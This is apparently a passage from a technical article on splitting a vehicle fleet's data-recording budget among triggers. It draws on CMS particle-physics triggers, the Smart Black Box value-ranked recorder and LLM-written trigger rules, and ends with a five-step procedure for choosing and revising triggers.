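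Precision is an average over all of a trigger's clips, so it can be a poor guide to which trigger should record the next ones. Suppose trigger D's first 20 clips contain 15 finds and its next 20 contain one, while trigger E's first 20 contain five and its next 20 contain four. D's precision is 40% and E's is 22.5%, but the next few clips should go to E because its latest 20 contained more finds.

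Engineers should compare yield per gigabyte if clips differ in size, and weight the yields if some finds matter more than others. The value of λ also shows how many wasted clips count as much as one missed find under the budget. By the 1/(*K* + 1) rule given earlier, a λ of 0.16 means about five. If that seems too few for a dangerous condition, the fleet needs a larger budget.

CMS divides its recording rate in a similar way. *The Trigger System of the CMS Experiment* (2008) explains that a trigger's share of the rate determines its threshold. Its guidelines set low thresholds for triggers on muons, a type of particle, because doing so uses little of the rate. They give triggers on bursts of energy a larger share because these fire much more often.

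### When triggers record the same events

If two triggers find the same event, the second clip adds little. *Strategy and performance of the CMS long-lived particle trigger program* (2026) therefore separates a trigger's total rate from its "pure" rate, which counts only the events that no other trigger selects. One group of triggers selected 393 events a second for the main data stream, and 311 of those were pure.

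Suppose that in the invented example A also records half of B's finds, and the recorder stores those events twice. B then adds only √*n* new finds, so the best ratio becomes 9 : 1 : 1. A should get about 115 clips and the others just under 13 each, which gives about 39 different finds, compared with 38 for the old split. If the recorder instead merges overlapping clips, the shared events take up no extra space, and B may deserve more of the budget than this calculation gives it. The budget should therefore be split to equalise new finds per new clip across the triggers.

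A trigger with a low pure rate can still be useful. If two triggers always fire together, each has a pure rate of zero, but removing both would lose everything they capture. Engineers should remove one trigger at a time and recalculate the rates after each removal.

### Clips that no yield estimate can justify

The equal-yield rule requires an estimate of each trigger's yield, but there may be no estimate for a novelty trigger. If the trigger has produced 100 clips and no finds, its true yield could still be as high as 3%. A strict version of the rule would soon give it no recording budget, even though its first find might be a previously unknown hazard.

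Physicists give anomaly triggers, which score how unusual a collision is, a small share of the recording budget. CMS runs two of them alongside triggers that look for specific patterns. According to *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026), the two selected more than four billion events in 2024, while the events that only they selected, called pure events, took up less than 1% of the first stage's total rate. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) reports that one of them has a budget of about 150 pure events a second at its medium setting, and that ATLAS, another detector at the collider, introduced its first anomaly trigger for 2026. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) found that the other CMS anomaly trigger mostly selected events that the regular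 triggers did not, so the small share let CMS keep data it would otherwise have lost.

Some clips should also go to randomly chosen windows. In the invented example, reserving 14 of the 140 clips leaves 126, which the triggers should split 81, 36 and 9. This lowers the expected finds from 44 to 42, but it lets engineers estimate what the triggers missed and find out how often a new threshold would fire on ordinary driving.

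CMS planned such a reserve early. *The CMS High Level Trigger* describes a plan to set aside about 1,000 events a second for calibration, with as little selection as possible. *Performance of the CMS Level-1 trigger in proton-proton collisions* (2020) describes how physicists used similar unselected data to adjust the thresholds until the expected total was below 100,000 events a second. They also train the anomaly triggers on such data.

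Random clips are also a safeguard in case the trigger scores are poor. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, a driving model scored 84.66 on a benchmark when trained with extra data chosen at random, and 84.50 with the same amount of data chosen for high uncertainty. That difference is well within the variation between runs. The comparison measured how useful the data was for training, rather than how well each method finds new conditions, but it gives little reason to fill the whole recording budget with high-uncertainty clips.

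### Ranking clips by value

With fixed thresholds, a recorder may fill its disk on a busy day and leave it half empty on a quiet one. The Smart Black Box avoids this by ranking clips and deleting the lowest-value ones first, so the lowest value still on the disk acts as a threshold that rises as better clips arrive. It also compresses low-value frames more heavily.

The 2019 version based its values on how rare each event was in about 15,000 hours of simulated highway traffic. Normal frames, which made up 92% of the data, got a value of 0.009. Hard braking got 0.37, and a conflict, in which another car cuts in dangerously close, got 0.72. The value of other cut-ins depended on distance, with 0.34 at 100 metres ahead and 0.53 at 30 metres.

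For each frame *i* in a clip, the recorder chooses an image quality *d*ᵢ between 0 and 1 to make this total as small as possible:

η Σ *c*ᵢφ(*d*ᵢ) − ζ Σ *v*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + Σ (*d*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ₋₁)²

Here *c*ᵢ is the frame's original size, φ(*d*ᵢ) is the share of that size left after compression, and *v*ᵢ is the frame's value. The first term penalises storage, the second rewards keeping valuable frames sharp, and the third penalises sudden changes in quality, so that frames next to an event also keep some detail. The weights η and ζ were 0.9 and 1.7.

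*The Smart Black Box* tested this on a simulated drive of 3 hours 12 minutes. Compression alone reduced the images from about 21 gigabytes to 1.8. The table compares how many frames the paper's method and first-in-first-out storage each kept on a smaller disk. First-in-first-out storage used the same compression but deleted the oldest data first.

| Disk | Method | Normal | Cut-in | Hard braking | Conflict |
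|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 MB | Value | 74,271 | 2,725 | 5,547 | 541 |
| 1,500 MB | First in, first out | 90,953 | 2,530 | 5,036 | 456 |
| 500 MB | Value | 21,135 | 1,182 | 1,599 | 541 |
| 500 MB | First in, first out | 31,207 | 738 | 1,719 | 113 |

Ranking by value kept every conflict frame even on the smaller disk, while first-in-first-out storage lost 79% of them. Ranking kept slightly fewer hard-braking frames on that disk because some cut-ins had a higher value. But first-in-first-out storage is a weak baseline, since it ignores image content. In the simulation, the recorder was also given the exact time of each event.

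Compression creates a further risk for novel conditions. The researchers ran an object detector on the compressed images and compared its output with its output on the originals. Agreement, measured as average precision, was 0.80 for conflict frames and 0.47 for normal ones. Compressing every image to a quality of 0.5 instead gave 0.67 for conflict frames and 0.68 for normal ones. A condition missing from the list of events counts as normal, so even if its clip is kept, compression may have removed the detail that engineers need.

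The 2021 version replaced the list with two learned scores and used real video. Its value for a frame is

*v* = min(1, α*s* + β Σ *w*ᵢ*o*ᵢ)

where *s* is the anomaly score based on forecasts of where objects will move, *o*ᵢ is the estimated probability that the frame shows accident type *i*, and *w*ᵢ is higher for rarer types. (The paper prints "max" instead of "min", which would give every frame a value of at least 1.) Both α and β were 1 in the main test.

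Feng and colleagues mixed 500 accident clips into 10,000 clips of ordinary driving, about 111 hours in total. With a 3.125-gigabyte limit, the recorder kept 1,706 of the 16,768 anomalous frames (10%), which was 77% more than the 962 that first-in-first-out storage kept. Fewer than 1% of the frames the recorder kept were anomalous. With a 25-gigabyte limit, it kept only 9% more anomalous frames than first-in-first-out storage.

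The value estimate was the weak point. The recorder kept normal frames at an average quality of 0.51 and anomalous ones at 0.58, so it barely distinguished between them. Anomalous frames took up 0.51% as much space as normal ones after compression, compared with 0.41% before. With perfect labels, the figure rose to 6.6%. The anomaly score alone separated the two groups better than the score combined with accident types.

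The test may also have overstated the recorder's performance. The accident clips came from a different collection than the ordinary driving, and the researchers had trained both scores on that collection. *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026) shows how mixing datasets can inflate results. Its novelty score reached an average precision of 0.89 on a mixture of datasets, where chance would give 0.50, but only 0.29 within a single dataset, where chance would give 0.24. The score had mostly learned to recognise which dataset a clip came from. The Smart Black Box's anomaly score follows the motion of objects instead of the whole image, so the effect may be smaller.

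Later designs, such as *ARGUS* and the closed-loop recorder by Reis and colleagues, assess new data by comparing it with what the vehicle has already observed or recorded. Reis and colleagues compared their feedback method with unfiltered recording and random selection, but not with the Smart Black Box, so it is unclear how much the newer value functions would improve on the older ones.

### Asking for a trigger in plain language

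Writing a trigger usually takes a programmer who knows the vehicle's signals and software. Reis, Rigoll and colleagues (2026), in *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection*, let a language model do it from a request such as "I need data with more than 5 cars." The model writes in a small language made for triggers. In that language, the request could become:

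```
TRIGGER many_cars (frequency=2) {
  PREDICATE(detect, class="car") AS cars
  PREDICATE(count, on="cars", operator=">", value=5)
}
```

Each predicate is a true-or-false test whose approved code is already on the vehicle. The example checks the data twice a second, detects cars, stores the result under the name "cars", and counts them. A trigger fires only if all its predicates are true, and NOT reverses a single predicate. The paper's text also mentions OR, but its printed grammar has no OR operator. Alternatives therefore need separate triggers, and the recorder saves data if any of them fires. The system also stores the names of the triggers that fired, which makes it easy to count finds and overlaps later.

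The researchers tested 14 requests on 35 hand-labelled road images. The language model gpt-oss-120b wrote each trigger both in the trigger language and as ordinary code. For comparison, the vision-language model gemma3:27b answered each request directly from the images.

| Method | Recall | Similarity of two versions | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger language | 0.66 | 0.97 | Fastest |
| Free code | 0.76 | 0.39 | In between |
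| Vision-language model | 0.75 | – | Slowest |

The similarity column shows how closely two triggers that the model wrote for the same request match in wording, where 1 means identical text. The gap was much smaller on a measure meant to reflect meaning instead of wording, where the scores were 0.92 and 0.80. Consistent triggers are easier to check and maintain, but the model can make the same mistake in both.

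The trigger language was faster and more consistent but had somewhat lower recall. With only 35 images, though, few can have matched any one request, so a handful could account for the difference in recall. The images also can't show how often a trigger would fire falsely in an hour of driving. Newer language models might write better triggers, but Reis and colleagues attribute most of the detection errors to the perception models the triggers use.

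A requested trigger can only find conditions that someone can describe. After the Phoenix collisions, an engineer could have requested clips of tow trucks pulling vehicles that faced backwards, but probably wouldn't have thought to do so before. Requested triggers therefore work best as a follow-up, collecting more examples after a novelty trigger, a disagreement or a random clip has revealed a new condition.

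### Choosing a set of triggers

An engineer could put these rules into practice in five steps:

1. State the conditions sought and what counts as a find. A correctly detected chequered car, for example, counts only if the goal is wider than finding errors. The engineer should also decide how many clips the fleet can store and review each week, and how much more a dangerous find is worth than a harmless one.

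2. Choose triggers that fail for different reasons. Wurst and colleagues propose running fixed rules and novelty scores side by side. For example, a braking trigger fails when the vehicle doesn't react, a camera–lidar comparison fails when both models miss the object, and a whole-image score fails when the object is small. Two novelty scores that use the same image features are likely to fail together.

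3. Set the thresholds from logged data. This requires complete recordings of ordinary drives on the roads where the fleet operates, plus staged examples of rare conditions. The engineer runs every candidate trigger on them, has reviewers label the highest-scoring windows, and adjusts the thresholds until the last 20 or so clips from each trigger contain about as many new finds. Small differences mean little, since one find in 20 clips is compatible with a yield anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. Two versions of a trigger should compete at the same number of recordings, as physicists did in *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation" LHCP26, 20/05/2026* (2026), where a new anomaly trigger caught more of most test signals than its predecessor at an equal total rate. Finally, the engineer runs the whole set together to measure how many clips it produces.

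4. Audit the misses. Reviewers check the random clips and use the methods described earlier to estimate recall. If they find a missed condition, they should work out why each trigger failed to fire. A score just below the threshold calls for a larger share of the budget, while a score no higher than in ordinary driving calls for a different kind of trigger.

5. Revise the set as yields change. A trigger for snow deserves fewer clips once the fleet has plenty of them, and a software update may create errors that no existing trigger detects. The system by Bally and colleagues can install new triggers from a central server, so revisions can be quick. But frequent changes make it hard to tell whether a condition has become more common or a trigger more sensitive. *Performance of the ATLAS Trigger System in 2010* (2011) describes a plan to limit changes to the main triggers to once a month for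 the sake of stable data. A fleet could do the same, with exceptions for urgent hazards, and store the trigger's version and threshold with every clip.
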